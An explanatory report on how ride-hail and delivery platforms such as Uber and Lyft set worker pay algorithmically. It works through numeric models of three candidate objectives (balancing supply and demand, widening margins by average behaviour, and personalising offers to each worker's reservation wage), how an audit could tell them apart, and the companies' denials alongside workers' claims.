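# What ride-hail and delivery platforms' pay algorithms optimize, and how they can be audited

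## How platform pay is set and what it means to ask for its objective

Ride-hail and delivery platforms such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash run apps that take a customer's order, find a worker, charge the customer and pay the worker. Most workers use their own vehicles and choose when to log in. For each job, the app shows a worker an offer with the pay and some details, and the worker has a few seconds to accept or refuse it. For years the pay came from a rate card, a published formula with a fixed amount per mile and per minute. Now software sets most of the pay job by job, and the companies do not publish the calculation.

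Uber describes the newer system as a way to balance what riders will pay against what drivers will accept. Many drivers, unions and researchers suspect that it learns the least each worker will take and offers close to that. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the campaign group Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam over dynamic pay, on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. Judging who is right requires knowing where in the system software sets pay and what it would mean for that software to have an objective.

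### One trip, from request to payment

Suppose a rider requests a 10-mile trip that should take 20 minutes. An algorithm first sets the rider's price. Uber says the inputs include distance, duration, traffic, weather and driver availability. *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a June 2026 Consumer Reports investigation, found that Uber and Lyft gave different consumers very different prices for identical rides.

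Uber calculates the driver's offer separately. *Upfront Fares, explained* lists its inputs as trip details (length, duration, pickup and drop-off points), real-time demand (including how likely the driver is to find another trip quickly) and historic data on demand and earnings by place and time. None of these inputs describes the individual driver, but the list is open-ended and gives no weights. An Uber spokesman gave The Markup a similar list for *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) and did not answer when asked whether it was complete. For Britain, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) adds the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel. That probability could be estimated for trips of this kind or for the particular driver, and only the second would make the offer depend on who the driver is.

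Software also picks the driver who sees the offer first. Both Uber and Lyft hold requests for a few seconds and match them in a batch. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains that Lyft's system scores every possible pairing of rider and driver, then chooses the set of pairings with the highest total score, using no rider or driver twice. In the paper's example, driver A is three minutes from the first rider and ten from the second, while driver B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. Although B is closer to the first rider, sending A to the first and B to the second takes eight minutes of driving in total, against twelve the other way round. Lyft can choose scores that suit its purpose, not just ones that measure minutes, and the choice affects which drivers get the good trips. Uber also has a feature called Trip Radar,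 which shows one trip to several drivers and gives it to whoever taps first.

Platforms also pay bonuses, for instance for completing a set number of trips or moving to a busy area. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides Uber's budget for driver incentives and rider promotions among cities every week, which staff used to do in spreadsheets. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes Lyft's real-time bonuses, which draw on a yearly budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. Because Uber pays bonuses, tips and waiting fees on top of the offer, an auditor who collects only offers will miss part of what drivers earn and could mistake a shift of money from offers to bonuses for a pay cut.

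The platform usually pays the driver the amount it offered. In Britain, according to Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2025), the company recalculates pay from the actual route in a few cases, for example when a trip exceeds the estimate by at least 20% and at least ten minutes. The platform keeps what remains of the rider's payment after the driver's pay, taxes and outside fees. On some trips nothing remains, and Uber's *How can pricing serve riders and drivers?* notes that the company receives no service fee when the driver earns at least as much as the rider paid.

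### From rate card to upfront pay

Under the old arrangement, the driver's pay was a fixed share of a fare that anyone could compute. In Uber's (2021) example, a 10-mile, 20-minute trip in San Francisco had a fare of $19.10, made up of a $2.20 base plus $0.39 per minute and $0.91 per mile. Uber kept 25% and the driver received $14.33.

Uber loosened the link between rider prices and driver pay in stages. By 2016 it was quoting riders a fixed price while still paying drivers for the miles they drove. Fortune (2016) reported that the company kept the difference whenever a trip was shorter than estimated. The next year Uber began to vary rider prices by route, using past data on what customers were willing to pay, and Fortune (2017) found that drivers were still paid by mileage and time. In California in 2021, Uber replaced its 25% fee with the difference between what the rider pays and what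 the driver earns. Drivers' rates per mile and minute did not change.

Uber began replacing those rates in August 2021, when it piloted a new driver earnings structure in several American cities. It called the new structure Upfront Fares. The general term is upfront pay, an amount that an algorithm fixes for each job before the job starts. The Markup counted 24 cities with Upfront Fares by March 2022. That July, in *Only on Uber*, Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi (2022), announced an expansion to most of the United States. Gardner's *What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* recounts that Lyft replaced its rate card too. The Markup names Instacart, DoorDash and Shipt among the delivery companies that had switched earlier.

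Britain went through the same changes in a different order. In October 2020, Uber began showing drivers there an upfront estimate based on time of day, distance, duration and surge, the extra pay at busy times. In March 2022, after a High Court ruling that operators must contract directly with passengers, Uber removed the rider's fare and its own fee from drivers' trip receipts. In January 2023, it added new factors to its London pay calculation, including the distance to the pickup and how busy the destination was, as it had already done elsewhere in the country. From then on, according to Binns and colleagues, the rider's price and the driver's pay varied independently, and a share that changed with every trip replaced the fixed 25% commission. (Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates the variable commission to 2022, which fits the earlier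 start outside London.) British sources usually call this system "dynamic pay" or "dynamic pricing". By December 2025, Uber's driver terms gave a fee range of 3% to 49% of the fare, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber reveals that service fees can reach up to 49%* (2025).

Upfront pay did give drivers something they had long asked for, which was to see the fare and destination before accepting a trip. Most American drivers had previously learned both only after accepting. Upfront pay also usually lets a driver who finds a shorter route keep the full amount, which the rate card did not. Khosrowshahi reported that in the pilot cities riders waited less and more trips were completed.

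In exchange, drivers lost the formula. Uber stopped posting time and distance rates, saying that drivers now see the fare on every request. But a driver can learn little from one fare about whether the next trip is likely to pay better, or whether pay for such trips has dropped since last month. A London driver quoted in Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a collection of interviews for Britain's Trades Union Congress, remembers putting mileage and time into a spreadsheet and getting the exact fare. Sam Vance, a driver in Columbus, Ohio, told The Markup that a 20.9-mile trip paid him $14.55 where he would once have expected about $21. That trip alone is weak evidence of a general cut, because Uber had said in advance that long trips would pay less and short ones more. Measuring the overall effect takes many trips, and the largest British collection of trip records shows lower hourly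 pay after the change.

### Four terms, with numbers

The take rate is the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps. On Vance's trip the customer paid about $30 and Uber kept $13.49, a take rate of 45%. Excluding sales tax from the total raises it to 48%. Many disputes over take rates come from differences in definition like this one. In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers at least 70% of rider payments each week after external fees. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies this policy in detail. If a driver's passengers pay $1,000 in a week and $200 goes to governments and other outside parties, the driver is guaranteed $560. Lyft can then keep up to $240, which is 30% by its own measure and 24% of what the passengers paid. Because the promise applies to weekly totals, Lyft may keep far more than 30% of any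 one trip.

Engaged time runs from accepting a job to finishing it and excludes the wait between jobs. A driver who is logged in for 60 minutes, engaged for 40 of them and paid $20 earns $30 per engaged hour but $20 per logged-in hour. Uber guarantees British drivers the minimum wage for engaged time only. Binns and colleagues point out that the UK Supreme Court upheld a wider definition in 2021 that counts waiting, and that the narrower definition lets Uber keep more drivers on standby at no extra cost.

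A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they will take a given job. A driver who would accept a trip for $12 but no less has a reservation wage of $12 for that trip. It can shift with the hour, the price of fuel or the offers on a rival app. Platforms don't observe it directly, but they have each worker's acceptance history, the record of which offers the worker took and refused, and each entry narrows the range. A driver who accepts a trip at $14 has a reservation wage of $14 or less for that trip, and one who refuses a trip at $10 has a reservation wage above $10.

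Monopsony power is an employer's power to cut pay without losing all its workers. A platform has a lot of it if drivers reduce their hours by only 5% when it cuts pay by 10%. A platform with none would lose every driver to a rival. A platform with monopsony power can pay little even if it makes every driver the same offer, so low pay does not show that the platform estimates each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay that driver would accept.

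### Two drivers and one trip

Ana and Ben are parked side by side in identical cars. At three o'clock, the app offers either of them $12 for a trip to the airport. At six, with a concert letting out nearby, it would offer either of them $17 for the same trip. This is market-responsive pay, which varies with place, time, demand and supply in the same way for everyone. Now suppose that at six the app offers Ana $17 and Ben $14 because Ben has been taking low-paying trips all week. This is personalized pay, which depends on who the worker is or what the worker did before, even when the job and the market are the same.

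The last condition is hard to meet in practice. If Ben is ten minutes up the road, he may get a higher offer than Ana because his pickup is longer, even though the software has used only his position. A company testing prices at random would also show them different amounts. Unequal offers are a reason to look further, but they don't by themselves establish that pay is personalized.

A platform can also treat drivers individually without changing the price of any trip. In 2021, Uber showed California drivers fares and destinations in advance only if they had accepted five of their last ten requests. Khosrowshahi told investors in February 2024 that Uber could do better at targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behavior, as quoted in a San Francisco Public Press report on driver protests. If the software sends poorly paid trips to drivers who tend to accept them, those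 drivers will earn less than others, even though any given trip would pay every driver the same.

### What "objective" can mean

People who argue about what a pay algorithm optimizes often have different things in mind. One is the company's business goal. Chen and colleagues, who worked at Uber, write that the company gives investors guidance on gross bookings, which measure how much business passes through the platform, and on net income, or profit.

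An engineer is more likely to use "objective" to mean the quantity that a particular model is trained or tuned to improve. Lyft's matching system learns to maximize a numerical reward over time. The reward is the driver's dollar earnings when the driver serves a request and zero when the driver sits idle. Azagirre and colleagues also report the project's success as more than $30 million a year in added revenue for Lyft. Driver earnings and Lyft's revenue can rise together because better matching means more completed rides and more money to share. The reward alone does not show that the software is designed to raise driver pay, because the matching system does not choose how much of each fare the driver gets.

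It is harder to tell what Uber's budget system optimizes. The system sets spending for each city and program, within a total budget and a minimum and maximum for each item. It maximizes a quantity written *obj*, minus a penalty for straying from a reference budget. Chen and colleagues print the equations and describe the aim as maximizing "business throughput", but they do not specify what *obj* measures.

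A company's business goal often differs from the targets its algorithms optimize. Profit is measured quarterly and depends on many factors, while a matching model must act within seconds, so engineers give it a target that can be measured quickly and that they expect to correlate with profit. Pricing, matching and bonuses are separate modules with their own targets, and each changes the conditions under which the others work. A company can therefore truthfully say "our matching reduces waiting times" without explaining what its pay system optimizes.

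The implied objective is the goal that would best explain a system's observed behavior, whatever its makers say. It is the only one of these objectives that an outsider can infer without documents, and it may surprise the makers too. For example, a model instructed to complete as many trips as possible on a fixed pay budget, with access to each driver's acceptance history, could learn to offer less to drivers who accept anyway and spend the savings on drivers who refuse. Its offers would then track drivers' reservation wages (the lowest pay each will accept), even though nobody had told it to find them. The inference is uncertain because more than one goal can fit the same behavior, especially when the observer sees few of the inputs.

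### Three candidate objectives

The first candidate objective is balancing supply and demand. Uber gives a similar account in its British guide, saying that pay rises when drivers are scarce to make trips attractive, and falls in quiet periods so that the price does not put riders off. Under this objective, the platform earns a margin, but it sets offers to get trips completed.

The second is to widen the margin using average worker behavior. Suppose the rider's payment leaves $20 to divide, and past data show that 85% of drivers accept such a trip at $14 and 80% at $12. The lower offer loses few drivers and leaves the platform $2 more on each accepted trip, so the platform offers everyone $12. This requires monopsony power and a good estimate of how drivers respond as a group, but no information about Ana or Ben individually.

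The third is widening the margin by using each worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay that worker will accept. If Ben's history suggests that he will accept $9 and Ana's suggests that she won't accept less than $13, the platform offers him about $9 and her about $13. Amos Toh, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told The Markup in 2022, when upfront pay had reached only those 24 cities, that this kind of algorithm could learn the lowest rate a driver will take. He added that he had no evidence of Uber doing this.

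## What different objectives would make a pay algorithm do

A small model shows how differently the three candidate objectives would set pay. A customer pays a fare P for a trip, and the platform makes one driver a take-it-or-leave-it offer of w. If the driver accepts, the platform keeps P − w. If the driver refuses, the trip does not happen and nobody earns anything. The platform does not know this driver's reservation wage, but it knows from past offers what share of drivers accept at each level of pay. Call that share F(w). A platform that wants the largest expected margin chooses w to maximize

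(P − w) × F(w).

A higher offer makes acceptance likelier but leaves the platform less to keep.

### One offer to one driver

Suppose the fare is $20 and drivers' reservation wages are spread evenly from $5 to $15. Then F(w) is (w − 5)/10, and the expected margin is (20 − w)(w − 5)/10. The margin is zero at $5, where nobody accepts, and at $20, where the platform keeps nothing. It peaks halfway between, at $12.50. At that offer, 75% of drivers accept, and the platform keeps $7.50 from each trip, or $5.63 per request on average. A driver who would have accepted $6 gets $6.50 more than that, an excess economists call the driver's surplus. This surplus averages $2.81 per request, counting refusals as zero.

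The platform could do other things with the same $20:

| Platform's rule | Share accepting | Average pay | Platform earns per request | Drivers' surplus per request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer everyone $12.50 | 75% | $12.50 | $5.63 | $2.81 | $8.44 |
| Offer everyone $15 | 100% | $15.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Pay each driver exactly the reservation wage | 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $10.00 |

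A platform that wanted every trip completed would offer $15 and earn only 63 cents less per request than with the best common offer of $12.50. Knowing each driver's reservation wage makes a much larger difference, nearly doubling the platform's earnings. Most of that gain comes from drivers who were already accepting $12.50 and are now paid $8.75 on average.

Personalized pay also raises the total from $8.44 to $10, which is the efficiency argument for it. A driver with a reservation wage of $14 turns down a common offer of $12.50, even though the customer would pay $20 for the trip, but accepts a personal offer of $14. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala 2026), a preliminary economics paper on Uber, similarly argues that a platform able to infer reservation wages can bring in choosier drivers, which shortens waits and lowers fares. But the common offer of $15 produces the same total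 and splits it evenly. In this example, personalized pay is more efficient only than a common offer that the platform has held down to widen its margin.

When a driver refuses a trip, a real platform can offer it to someone else, so the refusal may only delay the trip. Suppose the platform can try two drivers in turn and ignores the delay. It earns the most by offering the first driver about $9.69 and, if that driver refuses, offering the second $12.50. This earns it $7.82 per request without knowing anything about either driver. Someone comparing the two drivers' screens would see a gap of $2.81 for the same trip and might well suspect personalization, but the second offer was higher only because the first driver had refused.

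### How far average behavior can take a platform

The best common offer is the fraction e/(1 + e) of the fare, where e is the elasticity of acceptance, the percentage by which acceptances rise when the offer rises by 1%. At the common offer of $12.50, e is 1.67, so drivers get 62.5% of the $20 fare. When drivers react less to pay, the platform has more monopsony power and drivers get a smaller share.

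The same fraction appears in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (Fisher 2025), which models a platform that sets a price per hour of riding and a commission rate. Passengers care about waiting times as well as price, so a platform that pays drivers too little loses customers. Fisher fits the model to public figures on Uber from around 2017 and finds that a 1% rise in hourly earnings brings about 4.3% more driver hours. At that level of responsiveness, the share drivers keep is roughly a fifth lower than it would be on a platform with no monopsony power. After prices and waiting times adjust, the estimated loss in drivers' earnings is 15%. This estimate depends on the model, which infers Uber's market position from its prices by assuming that Uber maximizes profit. The result does show that a platform can cut pay substantially while applying the same commission rate to everyone.

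*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates how gig workers choose between offers and sets pay for each job to maximize the platform's profit. Its stated aim is to make offers attractive enough while "avoiding overcompensation". The algorithm beat rule-based pay by up to 7.5% when all workers had the same preferences and by up to 10% when they belonged to different groups. The paper leaves fairness between groups to future work. It shows that maximizing margin is a normal engineering problem with a workable solution, though it doesn't show what Uber or Lyft run.

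### Learning from what a driver accepts

To pay each driver exactly their reservation wage, a platform has to find out what that wage is. It can narrow it down from the offers the driver accepts and refuses, but a driver who knows this has a reason to refuse offers they would otherwise accept.

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) works out the general problem for a seller and a returning customer. The purchases gradually reveal how much the customer values the product, and the seller cannot promise not to exploit this. Kala's paper reverses the roles, so that Uber makes the offers without knowing the driver's reservation wage. There are two jobs, one after the other, and the driver's reservation wage is the same for both.

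Suppose each fare is $20, and drivers have a reservation wage of either $8 or $12. Everyone values a dollar from the second job at 90 cents today, a discount factor of 0.9.

On the second job, the platform offers whatever it has concluded the driver's reservation wage is, either $8 or $12. If an $8 driver who thinks ahead accepts an offer of w on the first job, the driver earns a surplus of w − 8 today but reveals the $8 reservation wage, so the second job will bring no surplus. Refusing earns nothing today, but the platform will take the driver for a $12 driver and offer $12 next time. That later surplus of $4 is worth $3.60 now. The driver will therefore refuse anything below $11.60, including an offer of $11 that pays $3 more than the reservation wage.

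An offer of $11.60 separates the two groups, because $8 drivers accept it and $12 drivers do not. Economists call this a screening offer. It is expensive, and the platform has the alternative of paying everyone $12 both times. The comparison goes like this:

- An $8 driver who accepts the screening offer leaves the platform $8.40 on the first job and $12 on the second, worth $10.80 today. The total is $19.20.
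- A $12 driver refuses the first job and leaves the platform $8 on the second, worth $7.20 today.
- With $12 for everyone on both jobs, the platform earns $8 plus $7.20, or $15.20 per driver.

If g is the share of $8 drivers, screening pays when 19.20g + 7.20(1 − g) is more than 15.20, which means g above two-thirds. In symbols, with z_low and z_high for the two reservation wages, the threshold is

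(P − z_high) / (P − z_low) = 8/12 = 0.67.

Screening saves the platform $4 on the second job with each $8 driver, but the driver demands the present value of that $4 to reveal that they are an $8 driver. The two amounts cancel, so the discount factor does not affect the result.

Short-sighted drivers are much cheaper to screen because they take any offer that covers their reservation wage, so a first offer of $8 is enough. Each $8 driver then brings the platform $12 and later a discounted $10.80, or $22.80 altogether. Screening pays once $8 drivers make up 51.3% of all drivers. Kala's draft gives 50% because its formula leaves out discounting. The denominator should be P − z_low + δ(z_high − z_low), where δ is the discount factor, and the draft's version holds only when δ is 1. When δ is 0, the correct threshold goes back up to 67% because the platform gains nothing from learning drivers'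 reservation wages. The correction is small here and does not affect Kala's conclusion that a platform can screen short-sighted drivers more often.

The draft's account is also incomplete where $8 drivers are very common. When they make up more than about 90% of drivers, the platform does better with a first offer of $8 that some of them accept and others refuse. So many of the drivers who refuse are $8 drivers that it is worthwhile for the platform to offer $8 again, and refusing no longer leads to a higher offer.

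### When refusing a good offer pays

Kala concludes that drivers can fight back by turning down some good offers early on. In the screening case, though, a driver gains by actually refusing only if he thinks ahead while the other $8 drivers do not. The platform offers $8, he declines at no loss, and the next offer is $12. When all the $8 drivers think ahead, their readiness to refuse pushes the first offer from $8 up to $11.60, and they accept it. If many drivers copied the lone driver's refusal, refusals would stop being good evidence of a high reservation wage, and the platform would have to respond differently.

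Drivers lose more by refusing an offer on a real app than in the model, because they may wait unpaid for the next request, which may be worse. A driver who does not know that refusals influence later offers has no reason to hold out and will behave as if short-sighted. A platform that learns from acceptances therefore benefits if drivers do not know that it does.

The result changes when there are three jobs instead of two. An $8 driver who reveals at the start that they would work for $8 gives up $4 on each of two later jobs, worth $3.60 and $3.24 today, so the first offer would have to be $14.84. But $12 drivers would accept that offer too and could then turn down the $8 offers that followed, so the platform could no longer tell the two groups apart by who accepted. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) explains a general result that Hart and Tirole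 proved for two types of buyer. Until the last few rounds of a long but finite series of sales, the seller charges the lowest price that any buyer might be willing to pay. The equivalent for pay is to offer every driver $12 until near the end.

This result shows that the profit from learning depends heavily on how drivers react to it. Taken literally, it also suggests that personalized pay is unprofitable, because drivers complete thousands of trips. But it holds only if drivers think many trips ahead, understand how the platform learns, and have a reservation wage that stays fixed for years, none of which is very realistic.

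It also explains why a platform might prefer to commit to its pay in advance. Suppose 80% of drivers have the $8 reservation wage. A platform that could commit to offering everyone $8 on both jobs would earn $18.24 per driver. If it instead learns from forward-looking drivers, it earns only $16.80, because it has to pay them to reveal their reservation wages. Devanur and colleagues prove the general result that a seller who cannot commit to future prices never earns more than one who can. Their proof assumes that buyers look ahead. If drivers are short-sighted, the platform earns more by learning from them, $19.68 per driver.

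A rate card is a commitment of this kind. Accepting a low-paid trip today cannot lower a driver's pay for the same trip tomorrow unless the company changes the card for everyone. A weaker promise also helps. Devanur and colleagues consider a seller who promises never to raise the price after a purchase, which for pay would mean never cutting a driver's offer after an acceptance. With 100 chances to sell to a buyer whose value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller earns an average of 25 with full commitment and about 7 with the weaker promise. With no commitment, the seller's revenue stops growing as the number of chances to sell increases.

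Another solution is for the seller not to recognize the buyer. Liang's lecture notes, *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (which share their title with the Hart and Tirole paper), point out that a seller who cannot identify returning customers earns as much from repeated rentals as one who can commit to future prices. A platform could get the same effect by keeping driver identity and acceptance history from the software that sets pay, provided drivers believed it was doing so.

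### Pay that varies without personalization

Pay can also vary widely under the balancing objective. Suppose 100 drivers are near a concert hall, with reservation wages spread evenly from $5 to $15. If 40 people want a ride, the platform can attract enough drivers by offering $9, but if 80 people want one, it has to offer $13. This is market-responsive pay, and the platform can set it without using anyone's history.

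Uber's surge pricing follows this logic, but a surge may be over by the time a trip ends. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) gives the theory behind the surge formula that Uber introduced for drivers around that time. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California. In the paper's model, the market switches at random between ordinary and surge periods, and drivers see the length of each trip and accept whichever trips maximize their long-run hourly earnings. The goal is a pay formula that makes accepting every trip the driver's best choice.

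Uber's older surge, which multiplied the whole fare, fails the test. If ordinary pay is 60 cents a minute and a surge doubles it, a 10-minute trip pays $12 and a 40-minute trip pays $48. When the surge is about to end, a driver who takes the short trip and then works 30 minutes at the ordinary rate earns $30. The long trip pays $18 more for the same 40 minutes, so the driver has good reason to refuse short trips and wait. If the surge instead adds a flat $15 to ordinary pay, the short trip pays $21 and the long one $39. A driver who takes the short trip and then works 30 minutes at the ordinary rate also earns $39. The platform spends $60 on the two trips under either formula.

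The exact formula in the paper is mτ + z·q(τ), where τ is the length of the trip, m and z are constants for the current state of the market, and q(τ) is the probability that the market will have changed state by the end of the trip. During a surge, q rises quickly and then levels off, so the second term is close to a flat bonus. Garg and Nazerzadeh simulated the flat bonus on 503,383 trips from RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas, by recalculating drivers' earnings on the assumption that they would have behaved the same way. At high surge, the bonus would have made short trips worth about $15 an hour more to drivers.

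Two drivers on the same street at the same time can therefore earn very different amounts per minute, $2.10 and 98 cents in the example, without any personalization. Under the model, a driver may also turn down a short surge trip because a better one is likely to come along, so the refusal is weak evidence of the least that driver would accept on a quiet afternoon.

The theory determines how pay should differ between trips, but not how high pay should be overall. Garg and Nazerzadeh write that driver payments should "primarily ensure that all requested rides are fulfilled", and their appendix applies this principle to a platform that maximizes profit. The platform scales all payments down until drivers earn only as much per hour as they could elsewhere, which does not change which trips are worth accepting. A company can therefore balance supply and demand trip by trip while holding down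 average pay. Uber's description of its system as balancing the two does not rule out that the system also aims to increase Uber's margin.

There is still a good case for balancing supply and demand. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) shows that when prices are too low, few drivers are idle, so the app sends them to distant customers. They serve nobody on the way, which makes idle drivers scarcer and the next pickup longer. Completed trips and earnings both fall. A platform with one price for all hours can avoid this only by keeping that price high, while surge pricing lets it charge less most of the time.

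Those lower prices hurt drivers. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber data to compare surge pricing with a uniform price level chosen by Uber. Surge raised total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue and riders' surplus by 3.57%, but reduced drivers' surplus by 0.98% and Uber's current profit by 0.50%. The loss to drivers was about 20 cents on a $20 fare, and those who worked long hours lost the most. Drivers can therefore lose from a pricing system that balances the market, even if it does not set prices based on who they are or raise the platform's profit.

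The 2020 version of Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* tests which goal best explains Uber's price level in Houston in early 2017, when it had no ride-hail competitor there. Prices were well below the level that would have maximized short-run profit and matched the level best for riders. Castillo suggests that Uber was giving up profit to keep customers. An outsider with enough data can therefore test one goal against another, but this finding predates upfront pay and concerns the general price level, so it can't show what Uber's driver offers maximize today.

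### What would distinguish the objectives

Average pay is a poor guide to which objective an algorithm is pursuing, because all three can lower it and personalization can also raise it. If 80% of drivers have a reservation wage of $8 and the rest have one of $12, the platform's best common offer for a single job is $8. Paying each driver their reservation wage raises average pay to $8.80, because the $12 drivers now work, but still leaves no driver with any surplus. Changes in average pay over time are no more reliable. In the two-job model, average pay for completed jobs falls from $11.60 for the first job to $8.80 for the second if drivers think ahead, but rises from $8 to $8.80 if they are short-sighted.

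The take rate on otherwise identical jobs is slightly more informative. When the fare in the first example rises from $20 to $25 and drivers' reservation wages stay the same, the best common offer rises from $12.50 to $15, and the take rate rises from 37.5% to 40%. Under full personalization, average pay stays at $10, so the take rate rises from 50% to 60%. A balancing platform may keep the take rate roughly level. Garg and Nazerzadeh describe a business rule that passes on about the same share of revenue to drivers in quiet and busy periods, even though the share varies from trip to trip. But Fisher's margin-seeking platform also charges every driver the same percentage. Fisher also quotes Khosrowshahi as saying that Uber "optimizes for an average take-rate", which many different patterns across individual trips would satisfy.

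Pay differences between drivers are more informative when measured in offers than in completed trips, because differences in completed trips appear under every objective. Suppose Ana rejects anything below $13, Ben rejects anything below $9, and the app shows both of them the same two offers, $10 and $14. Ben accepts both and averages $12, while Ana accepts only the second and averages $14. Ben has the lower rejection rate and the lower pay per trip, which is the pattern personalized pay would produce, even though the platform made both drivers the same offers.

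Even if pay does depend on a driver's past, the algorithm may not be using reservation wages. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2023), in *Driving the Drivers*, found that a ride-hail company in Asia profiled drivers by their work schedules and that those the algorithm favored earned 8% more per hour. An audit therefore has to separate the effect of when drivers worked from the effect of which offers they refused.

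The objectives differ most in how offers respond to refusals. If every driver's reservation wage in the first example rose by $2, the best common offer would rise by $1. If only Ben's rose by $2, a platform using average behavior would hardly change its offer, while a platform that tracked his reservation wage would raise only his offer, by $2. In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction that also follows from at least one other objective.

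| Objective | Average pay | Spread between drivers offered the same job at the same moment | Take rate as the fare rises for the same job | Effect of a driver's own acceptance history on offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance supply and demand | Rises when drivers are scarce; may be lower overall than with uniform prices* | None* | Roughly level if the platform passes on a fixed share of revenue* | None* |
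| Widen the margin using average behavior | Lower than needed to fill every trip* | None* | Rises*, or stays level under a single commission rate* | None*; widespread refusals raise offers for everyone |
| Widen the margin using each driver's reservation wage | Usually lower*, but can rise if choosier drivers start accepting | Wide once the platform has learned | Rises*, and more steeply | Offers fall after acceptances and rise after refusals |

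## What companies and workers say about how pay is set

Uber denies that a driver's past acceptances and refusals affect the pay it offers. It gave its most detailed denial in April 2023, after an American radio program interviewed Veena Dubal, a law professor who had accused ride-hail apps of personalizing pay. Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) quotes a spokesperson's written statement that "Uber does not personalize fares to individual drivers." The spokesperson added that Uber does not consider a driver's race, ethnicity, acceptance rate, total earnings or prior trip history when it calculates fares.

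Uber had given a similar answer in a December 2021 letter to Worker Info Exchange, a British group that campaigns for drivers' data rights. Uber's data protection team wrote that claims of pricing based on "user-profiling" were unfounded. Dubal (2023) quotes the letter in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* and comments that there is no way to judge its accuracy.

### What the denial covers

According to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*, Uber called it "categorically false" that the algorithm it runs in the United States and in markets like London uses personal data or profiling to set fares. If the denial is true, the software cannot be setting fares close to each driver's reservation wage, and the probability that a driver will cancel, one of the inputs to British pay, does not come from that driver's record.

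The 2023 statement may not cover every way of personalizing pay. An acceptance rate is a single number, while an acceptance history also contains the amounts a driver took and refused. A refused offer never becomes a trip, so "prior trip history" may not include it. A company that does not personalize fares to "individual drivers" could also still pay groups of drivers differently. Drivers in Dubal's study generally believed that the apps give newcomers better fares and bonuses to draw them in, and the statement does not address that. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) is more thorough about riders' prices, ruling out differences between customer segments as well. This may be reading too much into a press officer's sentence, but Uber could clarify its position on drivers' pay by adding another.

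Uber could also widen its margin using data on how drivers behave on average without contradicting its denial. In 2024 it told Computer Weekly that upfront pricing uses real-time information to find "the best price to appeal to the drivers in the area". That description fits both a company trying only to fill every trip and one looking for the lowest common offer that enough drivers will accept. Uber also said it aims to rebalance supply and demand and keep pickup times as short as possible, but neither aim determines how much of the rider's payment goes to the driver.

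### Bonuses and the order of dispatch

Uber's 2023 denial about fares applies to only part of what a driver earns. It covers surge, because Uber says an upfront fare includes any surge on the trip. But Uber accounts separately for Quests, its bonuses for completing a set number of trips, and for other driver promotions. Along with the denial, Uber mentioned that drivers of electric vehicles get an extra $1 per ride, so pay can depend on the vehicle even when the fare is the same.

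Bonuses could personalize pay much more than that. Suppose Uber offers Ana and Ben $14 for every trip, and each completes 50 trips in a week. Uber had promised Ana a $100 bonus for reaching 50 trips but offered Ben none, because his record suggested he would drive that much anyway. Ana averages $16 a trip and Ben $14, even though their fares were the same.

Uber says it does something similar with riders. Its published principles on pricing and promotions state that it does not use personal data to personalize prices, but may use such data to choose who gets a discount, such as a rider who has not used the app for a while. If two riders see a price of $20 and one has a $4 discount, one pays $16 and the other pays $20, but Uber would say the price was the same for both. Uber's denial that it personalizes prices therefore does not cover promotions. The principles apply to what American consumers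 pay, so they are not evidence about drivers.

Drivers say their bonuses differ. Dubal gives the example of a Quest that pays somewhere between $50 and $200 for 100 rides in a week. Nicole Moore, a part-time driver and a leader of the California group Rideshare Drivers United, told her that some drivers get no Quest in a given week and that others get different amounts. Drivers can easily check this by comparing screens, but the reason is harder to find, because a random trial of bonus sizes would look the same to them as bonuses matched to each driver's habits. Neither Lyft's research paper on matching (Azagirre and colleagues) nor Uber's on its incentive budget (Chen and colleagues) covers how the company chooses which drivers get a bonus, or the pay for one driver's next trip.

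Uber's *US Algorithmic Transparency 2026* explains that dispatch uses fixed rules to limit the choice to available drivers, and that machine-learned predictions, "such as estimated travel times", then influence which driver gets the offer. Travel time is only an example, so Uber may use other predictions too. Two years earlier, Uber's chief executive had described more personalized matching.

### What Uber told investors

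On an earnings call in February 2024, an analyst asked Khosrowshahi about taking upfront fares to more countries. He said Uber was concentrating on tuning the product instead. Since drivers could now see destinations before accepting, Uber had learned that some want long trips, some want the airport and some avoid the suburbs, he said, so it was focusing on offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He added that pay had moved from flat time and distance to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver", according to Insider Monkey's *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

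Worker Info Exchange took this as an admission that Uber personalizes both pay and the allocation of work. Uber replied to Computer Weekly that Khosrowshahi had been talking about drivers' preferences, not about setting individual prices.

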